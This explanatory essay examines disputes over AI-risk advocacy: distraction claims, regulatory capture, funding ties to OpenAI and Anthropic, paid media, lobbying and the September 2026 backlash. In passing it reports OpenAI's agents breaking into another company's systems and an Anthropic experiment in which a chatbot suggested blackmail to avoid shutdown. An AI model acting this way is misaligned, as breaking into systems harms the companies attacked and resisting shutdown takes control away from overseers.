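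These results address only one way in which the third step of the argument could be true. If voters stopped caring about bias after hearing about extinction, legislators would have less reason to act on it. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that voters respond this way, at least after one short exposure. They did not study how legislators divide their time, which was Raji and Venkatasubramanian's concern. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanise AI, also treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulatory attention as open questions. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay sympathetic to the advocates, goes too far in citing the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

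Some civil-society critics no longer see a choice between addressing present harms and addressing future ones. Fight for the Future, which distrusts the industry's leaders but believes their warnings, demanded in September 2026 that rules address both the harm companies had already done and the harm they might do in future. Its director, Evan Greer, wanted lawmakers to listen to independent experts and affected communities, and to avoid "entrenching the largest players".

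### Capture

Greer's last demand is about regulatory capture. That dispute began with the licensing plan that Senator Blumenthal and a Republican colleague, Josh Hawley, proposed in 2023. The capture argument also has three steps.

1. Licensing burdens small firms most. Raji said that only some companies could cope with a licensing regime, so it would entrench existing monopolies. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that rules for frontier models would impose costs specifically on companies with vast resources, and so give start-ups an advantage.

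2. The advocates' main funder has ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Nobody denies the ties, but they do not prove a financial motive.

3. Safety rules therefore serve the incumbents. This conclusion could be a claim about effects or about motives, and the two need different evidence. A sincere campaigner can help a monopoly by accident, and a company can profit from a rule that also protects the public.

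Marc Andreessen, the co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, made the same charge as Raji in June 2023, though he wanted fewer rules and she wanted different ones. His essay *Why AI Will Save the World* borrows an economist's comparison with Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol. Baptists campaigned for the ban because they thought drink was evil, and bootleggers gained from it because they sold drink illegally. Andreessen casts the believers in AI risk as the Baptists, and the bootleggers as chief executives who want the government to protect them from start-ups and open-source rivals. In this comparison, most of the believers are sincere. David Sacks credited Anthropic with less sincerity in October 2025, when he accused it of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Jack Clark, the company's co-founder and policy head, called the attack "perplexing", according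 to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

### One compliance cost under two rules

The effect of a rule depends heavily on its details. Suppose that complying with a rule costs every firm it covers $5 million a year, regardless of size. One version requires every AI developer to get a licence. The other applies only to developers that use more than a set amount of computing power to train a model.

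| Invented firm | Yearly revenue | Licence for all | Rule above a compute threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giant | $50 billion | 0.01% of revenue | 0.01% of revenue |
| Challenger training its first frontier model | $500 million | 1% of revenue | 1% of revenue |
| Start-up with a small model | $10 million | 50% of revenue | Nothing |

Requiring every company to hold the licence would probably put the start-up out of business and barely affect the giant, so Raji is right about this kind of rule. Under the threshold rule the start-up pays nothing, so Levine is right that the cost falls on larger firms. But he overstates the benefit to start-ups, because the giant pays only 0.01 percent of its revenue, which will not slow it down. The threshold also doesn't help the challenger, which pays 1 percent of its revenue, a hundred times the giant's share. That is unlikely to decide who wins, though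 a licence can do more damage than its price alone if the regulator takes a year to grant it or refuses.

The threshold could also hurt the start-up indirectly. Many small firms build products on large models that other companies let anyone download. If the rule made those companies stop releasing them, the start-up would lose the model its product depends on, even if it never needed a licence itself.

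Real proposals fell between the two versions. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on catastrophic risks, was close to the threshold rule because it mainly covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. The Blumenthal-Hawley framework was broader, covering models as advanced as GPT-4 and also systems for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, which smaller firms make too. That breadth made Raji's worry about small firms more plausible. It also shows that a licensing plan could address one of the present harms that critics accused the advocates of ignoring.

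### What the companies did

Several of the largest AI companies fought safety rules, which one would expect them to support if the rules protected them. Politico's May 2024 article on the industry's lobbyists described a loose campaign against strict rules for frontier models. IBM and Meta led it, and Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz, some smaller start-ups and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch took part. They argued that AI was mainly a business opportunity and that strict safety rules would hand America's lead to China. Axios (2024) reported the same month that Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator were stepping up their visits to lawmakers.

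The campaign had results. Representative Ted Lieu said in 2023 that frontier models "freaked" him out. By 2024 he was co-chairing the House's AI task force, and he told Politico he would need to know the specific threat before he could legislate. The task force's chair, Jay Obernolte, called licences for frontier AI "the wrong path" after months of conversations with IBM and its allies. The advocates' influence on these legislators had weakened within about a year, which also counts against the idea that they controlled what Congress thought about.

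The campaign does not rule out regulatory capture, because AI companies have different interests. Meta let anyone download its models, and Nvidia sold chips to every developer, so both stood to lose from limits on who could build or share AI. The Economist's *Why tech giants want to strangle AI with red tape* argued that some firms wanted rules in order to hold back open-source competitors. That theory best fits companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell access to their models without releasing them.

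OpenAI's conduct only partly fits the charge that large AI companies support regulation to protect themselves from rivals. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, urged Congress in 2023 to license AI developers. Fifteen months later, as AI Now points out, the company was lobbying against California's SB 1047, which AI Now regards as a narrow bill. One explanation is that OpenAI risked little by supporting regulation in 2023, when no bill was close to passing. Another is that it wanted federal rules rather than a different set in each state. Neither explanation implies that OpenAI saw the California bill as protection from its rivals.

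Anthropic has been friendlier to regulation but did not support licensing, the measure that critics feared most. Clark wrote in June 2023 that he opposed it because it "looks like picking winners". Anthropic also opposed SB 1047 at first. After the bill was amended, the company told California's governor that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain. The governor vetoed the bill.

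By 2026 people at OpenAI and Anthropic were funding opposite sides of the debate over AI safety rules. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had supplied much of the money for Leading the Future, according to Sludge (2026), while Anthropic had given $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour such rules. Both companies had received money from Moskovitz or his foundation in their early years, so that funding is a poor guide to what a company will lobby for.

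Congress has not enacted licensing, so nobody has observed its effects. AI Now describes a less visible kind of capture, for which there is more evidence. It argues that interest in existential risk brought governments closer to the industry, because most of the safety measures that followed were voluntary and led by companies. Anthropic and Scale AI, for example, worked with the British and American AI safety institutes on testing. Governments needed access to the models, but working together also let the companies help decide what counted as safe. Stoller, who writes about monopoly power, made a similar point in September 2026, as AI executives were warning of disaster. He thought the more immediate danger was letting the people who build AI decide how to govern it.

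### The funder's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic

The ties to OpenAI began in 2016, when Altman led a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company. Fortune (2025) reported that Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and that Holden Karnofsky, then head of Open Philanthropy, sat on OpenAI's board until 2021. OpenAI and Asana also shared a director, Adam D'Angelo. Levine said that the 2017 grant was for safety work and bought no shares.

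The ties to Anthropic are closer. Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in the company in 2021, though Politico did not report his share. In 2023 Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants on AI policy, held one of Anthropic's four board seats. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, joined the five-member trust that helps oversee the company. Levine said Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic, and RAND said the same of Matheny.

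Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, was once her brother Dario's roommate, and now works at the company. Each of its seven co-founders holds about 240 million shares, according to *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026). *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the co-founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their equity, a commitment worth $112 billion at the price of November's share offering.

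Nobody has published the size of Moskovitz and Tuna's own stake in Anthropic. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Matrice Jacobine, 2026) reproduces a New York Times article of 19 November 2026, which says only that the stake would be worth billions. Anthropic went public that day at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, so each 0.1% of the company was worth $1.5 billion.

Moskovitz told Politico in 2023 that any returns from Anthropic would go "entirely" back into the couple's philanthropy. According to Levine, they moved the whole stake into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally. Levine declined to name the nonprofit. If that account is right, personal greed does not explain the advocates' funding well. But a donor who plans to spend the returns on good causes still has a reason to want large returns, and outsiders cannot check where the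 money goes while the nonprofit is unnamed.

Moskovitz's public statements do not sound like attempts to raise the share price. In the New York Times article, published on the day of the listing, he said that AI was moving too fast and that Anthropic and its competitors "should slow down and stop racing". He asked this of Anthropic as well as its competitors, although a slowdown that bound every company might still suit the ones in front.

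Funding can also influence the advocates when nobody has a bad motive. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* argues that a funder has captured an organisation once its money makes the organisation less able to publish findings that would hurt the funder, even if there are no such findings yet. That risk is growing as donations from Anthropic's staff and founders reach the field. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has already accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reported her accusation, although Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, has said "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". A refusal proves little by itself, since a funder may simply think a group ineffective.

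Berger's organisation also pays for scrutiny of AI companies. It awarded $36.6 million to Redwood Research, one of two groups that OpenAI called in after its agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, in July 2026. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* warns that budgets for such work may come to depend on AI companies' share prices. The other group, METR, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. It has also turned down other donations to protect its impartiality.

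## Is public fear of AI bought? The "Doomer Industrial Complex" charge of 2025 and 2026

In November 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's AI and crypto czar, extended the argument about the advocates' money from officials to the general public. He wrote on X that Americans' distrust of AI was manufactured. He said a few donors with ties to effective altruism had spent more than $1 billion, and that this "propaganda money" had paid for a worldwide campaign of warnings about "Godlike" AI. As evidence that the campaign had worked, he cited polls in which 83 percent of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 percent in the United States, Roytburg reported.

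The sum is about right. Open Philanthropy had put about $330 million into the field by 2023, and Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports $168 million for 2024 and $351 million for 2025. That is about $850 million from one funder, not counting Jaan Tallinn's donations or Vitalik Buterin's gift to the Future of Life Institute. But much of this money paid for technical research that few people outside the field read, so the total is a poor measure of spending on public opinion.

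### Weiss-Blatt's map

Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture who has spent years mapping the hundreds of university labs, nonprofits and blogs that work on existential risk from AI. She traces much of their money to Dustin Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, with Moskovitz's grantmaker "by far" the largest source. She concludes that this "inflated ecosystem" is "not a grassroots movement. It's a top down one."

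A shared funder is a reason not to treat the groups' opinions as independent, but a map of funding can't prove coordination. A donor might support ten think tanks because all ten already worry about AI. Their reports would then sound alike even if their staff never spoke to one another. To prove coordination, Weiss-Blatt would need evidence such as shared drafts, instructions from the donor, or grants that depended on a particular message.

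Coefficient Giving's own account partly supports the description "top down". It sees helping to create missing organisations as part of its job, and it encourages existing grantees to propose bigger plans. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Fortune that the field was nevertheless "more fragmented and less sinister" than Sacks and Weiss-Blatt made out. He added that wealthy people's agreement about a risk "isn't an argument against it", which is true but does not explain why the public agrees.

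### Does the money explain the fear?

The comparison with China is weak evidence for Sacks's explanation, because the two countries differ in many ways besides how much advocates spend. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 gives the same two figures, from a 2024 Ipsos survey, along with 40 percent for Canada and 36 percent for the Netherlands. Sacks would have to explain why the Dutch, whom American donors had little reason to target, were even less enthusiastic than Americans.

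The timing also fits his charge poorly. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, donors spent the previous decade trying to persuade elite institutions and only recently began trying to reach a mass audience. Most of the paid videos came after the 2024 survey.

What people fear about AI is a better test. If a campaign about extinction had made Americans distrust AI, extinction should be among their main worries. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety and would presumably have preferred a different result, found that the public ranked it lowest among possible concerns, below job losses and damage to human relationships. A Gallup poll cited in Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) found that 70 percent of Americans opposed data centres in their area. Their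 main reasons were the environment and quality of life, which the advocates' donors had not paid to publicise.

By September 2026, however, fear of extinction was widespread. Nolan and Forlini cite a Politico poll in which 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. This fits Seismic's ranking, since someone can take extinction seriously and still worry more about losing a job. The poll followed a summer of alarming news, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company and the heads of the leading AI firms issued warnings. Those events are at least as likely to have moved opinion as any grant.

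Messages about extinction can still make people somewhat more worried about it, as Hoes and Gilardi found in their experiments. A well-funded campaign could plausibly add to that fear, but it doesn't explain the broader dislike of AI well, because that dislike is mostly about other things.

### Paid creators and newsroom grants

The best evidence for Sacks's charge is that advocates now pay people to talk about AI risk. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley supported about a dozen online creators for eight weeks and required 60 percent of what they posted during that period to be about AI's effects on society, which could include automation at work as well as catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month.

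Paid videos have brought ControlAI, a British nonprofit, a far larger audience than its own YouTube channel has. The channel's videos drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration drew 1.6 million and a sponsored episode of the science channel SciShow drew 1.8 million. ControlAI's chief executive, Andrea Miotti, said there was a "massive awareness gap with the public" and that people got their information from new media. Hank Green, who presents SciShow, answered that he wanted viewers to hear a variety of views. He leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us", so the sponsorship had evidently not bought his opinion.

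Alarming videos can also find an audience without a sponsor's help. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, described one that flopped at first, about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid a shutdown. He replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail from deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views. That is a reason to distrust some of this material, but the incentive to use the more alarming title came from YouTube's audience.

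The advocates' opponents buy attention in the same way. Build American AI, an offshoot of the super PAC Leading the Future, ran a $10 million campaign for a single national AI policy. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, citing Wired, recounts that marketing agencies offered influencers about $5,000 per TikTok video to spread the campaign's message that China's progress in AI threatens Americans. At that price, the Future of Life Institute's monthly budget would pay for about 20 videos.

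Journalism grants raise a harder problem, because readers may expect more independence from reporters than from influencers. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays for reporters at news organisations that have included Time, Bloomberg, The Verge and NBC News. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* records about $26 million in donations since 2022, 89 percent from Coefficient Giving and 8 percent from Tallinn. In October 2026 the centre promised to spend $10 million on AI coverage by the end of 2027, according to *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani 2026). *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel 2026) reported that the first grant was $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, an NPR video podcast, and that NPR was to get a separate $250,000.

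The arrangement caused a dispute in late 2025. A Tarbell fellow at NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofits that criticised it, including the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI complained privately to NBC that the institute helped to fund Tarbell, and NBC added a disclosure to the article. Tani (2025) notes in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* that OpenAI objected to who had paid for the reporting, rather than to the reporting itself. The institute's share of Tarbell's funding was tiny, $150,000 according to Manifund's records, and it is Coefficient Giving's share that should concern an editor.

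Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, said that the centre "never directs coverage, assignments, or angles". The centre says it chooses fellows for "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment", according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. Coefficient Giving said it had no part in decisions about coverage. People at three of the host organisations told Tani that the fellows answered to the newsrooms' own editors. Some of the fellows' work has been critical of Anthropic or positive about AI. Tani still thought editors should hesitate before hosting reporters whose salaries come from a group with a viewpoint on the story. Funders can also increase the number of articles about AI, and the number of reporters who build careers covering it, without influencing any individual article.

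OpenAI also funds journalism. *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the company added $10 million, half of it in product credits, to a programme of AI fellowships at the Lenfest Institute. OpenAI also promised the American Journalism Project $5 million, plus $3 million in credits. An OpenAI executive said such partnerships "demonstrate that the technology can benefit society" (Axios, *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news*, 2026). So both sides hope their grants will affect how people see AI. Tarbell's grants are more sensitive for a newsroom because they pay for coverage of AI itself.

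### The "$43 billion machine"

In spring 2026 the Bull Moose Project's *The $43 Billion Machine* gave a much larger figure than Sacks had. It described a network of effective altruist donors and people from Anthropic, with $43 billion behind it. The Bull Moose Project is a conservative group that shares an address and financial ties with the Conservative Partnership Institute. Trump's former chief of staff oversees the institute, and Trump gave it $1 million, according to Pixel Envy. The New York Post publicised the report and quoted the head of Build American AI without telling readers who funded his group.

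The report's politics do not make its arithmetic wrong, but the headline adds together very different things.

| What the figure counts | Amount |
|---|---|
| Money spent plus money pledged | $43.7 billion |
| Money spent, by all the donors and for all purposes | $5.9 billion |
| Coefficient Giving's grants for all causes | $3.9 billion |
| Coefficient Giving's AI grants by the end of 2025 | About $0.85 billion |
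| Coefficient Giving's AI grants by the end of 2024 | About $0.5 billion |

The first step is to subtract the $37.8 billion that donors had promised but not yet given, since unspent money cannot have made anyone afraid of AI. Most of it seems to be the Anthropic co-founders' pledge of shares, which had risen in value to $112 billion by November but could also fall. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked people in the field how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80 percent of their value within two years, and one put the chance above 10 percent. A fall of that size would reduce the pledge to about $22 billion.

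Of the $5.9 billion that remains, $3.9 billion is everything Coefficient Giving has granted, including its work on global health and farm animals. Calculating the share for AI requires totals from the same date. Coefficient Giving had given away about $7 billion by September 2026 and was on track to give $2 billion that year, according to Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. It gave over $1 billion in 2025, according to Berger (2026), *2025 Letter from the CEO*. Its total at the end of 2024 was therefore probably a little over $4 billion, so the report's $3.9 billion roughly fits that date.

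By then it had spent about $500 million on AI (about $330 million plus $168 million), or 13 percent of $3.9 billion. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* quotes an earlier analysis that put the share at 12 percent. If the report's total instead runs to the end of 2025, the AI grants come to about $850 million, or 22 percent.

Either way, Coefficient Giving's AI grants were between 1 and 2 percent of the $43.7 billion headline figure. Its yearly totals cover technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, so they may omit some grants for policy work. But even twice the larger amount would be less than 4 percent of the headline figure.

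The other $2 billion came from a wider group of donors, including the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings. The report also counts $611 million in political giving, nearly all of it to Democrats. Rich Democrats have many reasons to give to their party, and the report's summary does not separate donations about AI from the rest.

The figure is more accurate as a forecast. Coefficient Giving expects to commit over $1 billion to AI safety in 2026, more than in all previous years combined, and says it is preparing for many new donors. Its largest AI grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for research on making AI systems behave as intended. If even a tenth of the Anthropic founders' pledge eventually went to public campaigns, Sacks's charge would be much more plausible than it was when he made it.

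### Election money and lobbying

A complaint from 2023 was that the money in AI policy was "overwhelmingly lopsided" towards the advocates. By 2026, this was true of only one kind of money.

| Kind of money | Advocates | AI industry and other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Elections, 2026 cycle | $48 million spent by safety groups and individual donors | More than $180 million given by AI companies, executives and investors |
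| Registered lobbying on AI, 2025 | Part of the 18 percent of hirings by non-corporate clients | 82 percent of hirings |
| Grants for research, fellowships and think tanks | Over $1 billion expected from Coefficient Giving in 2026 | No comparable total |

The election figures come from different counts that overlap. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports spending by safety groups and donors, while the Campaign Legal Center counted gifts to super PACs and to groups that don't have to name their donors. The Center's total includes Anthropic, which gave at least $20 million to a group on the advocates' side. Excluding Anthropic, the industry still gave about three times what the advocates spent.

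Leading the Future raised $125 million in 2025. Its rival Public First, which favours tighter rules, set out to raise $50 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that their networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million on the race of Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state AI safety law. Both sides then became cautious, putting only 5 percent of their direct spending into closely fought general election races. Observers told Sledge that the super PACs had realised how much the public disliked AI. Leading the Future also lost a planned second donation of $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, partly because of a staff revolt at OpenAI. The industry's allies had plenty of money and the public still disliked AI, which suggests that money cannot easily settle what Americans think of it.

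Companies dominate registered lobbying even more clearly. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026) found that 3,570 federal lobbyists, about a quarter of the total, worked on AI at some point in 2025. The 30 clients with the most AI lobbyists were all companies or trade groups. The non-corporate share includes unions and universities as well as catastrophic-risk advocates. The 82 percent corporate share shows that officials heard from companies far more often than from anyone else, but it doesn't measure opposition to the advocates, because many of the corporate lobbyists also worked on other subjects and not all of their clients opposed safety rules.

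Grants are the exception, because no comparable donor on the other side has paid for so many researchers and fellows. Merve Hickok, who runs a nonprofit that promotes fairness and accountability in AI, objected to the money on both sides. She said it had polarised the field and undermined policy when AI's effects on civil rights needed more attention.

### September 2026

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, announced his resignation from Anthropic in a series of posts that drew 173 million views by the end of the month. He warned that the companies were gambling with humanity's survival. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described how millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely put the odds of catastrophe at 10 or 20 percent.

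In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026) suspected that Coxon's warning was a performance. He wrote that Coxon had believed in the danger long before he joined either company, and that a network of effective altruists had helped him choose when to speak out. Goertzel conceded that Coxon's fear seemed "heartfelt". If Goertzel is right about the history, Coxon was not a programmer who suddenly became alarmed, but that has little bearing on whether his warning is correct.

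Senior officials responded by attacking effective altruism. A Pentagon account posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and the White House shared it. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, called the movement's ideology "dangerous". Trump wrote that fears of AI taking over the world were "a HOAX". A White House memo accused the movement of preferring "shrimp over families", according to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). "Shrimp" referred to grants for animal welfare. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, had already told Smith that "being weird is a cost", but that philanthropy should support causes that have a good ethical argument and lack majority support.

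On 29 October The Stanford Review, a student paper, claimed to have found a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a slowdown. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026) focuses on an open letter of 28 July in which 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the government to slow the automation of AI research. Two nonprofits openly helped to organise the letter. Wang connects one to effective altruism through its leaders' past jobs, political donations and a forum account from 2015, and the other through its funders. These links are good evidence that the organisers moved in the same circles, but not that the letter and Coxon's resignation six weeks later were part of one plan. Nor did the organisers cause the break-in by OpenAI's agents that prompted the letter.

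Tyler Johnston asked the same question about the critics in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026), published in the newsletter Model Republic. Johnston collected more than 10,000 posts from dozens of accounts and sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult". Each became much more common just after Coxon resigned. Many of the most active accounts had ties to Leading the Future, Andreessen Horowitz or the White House. Johnston acknowledged that others had no known link to the industry, and that well-funded safety groups deserve scepticism too.

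Johnston's evidence has the same limitation as Wang's. He searched for accounts making these attacks, so he could not show what share of all criticism came from the industry. People with similar interests also often react to the same news in the same week without planning to. A reader who finds coordination in either Johnston's or Wang's data should accept it in both.

Effective altruists mostly replied that outsiders had misunderstood them. Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, said their ideas were "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes". Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs the movement's giving pledge, thought it was good that the movement had no leader, even if its story sometimes went untold.

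Robinson also said it would be false to equate the movement with AI safety, because global health had received much more money for many years. That description is already out of date for the movement's largest funder, Coefficient Giving. Its AI grants were about a third of its giving in 2025 and will be roughly half in 2026, though it still funds health on a large scale, with $175 million in 2026 for charities that GiveWell recommends.
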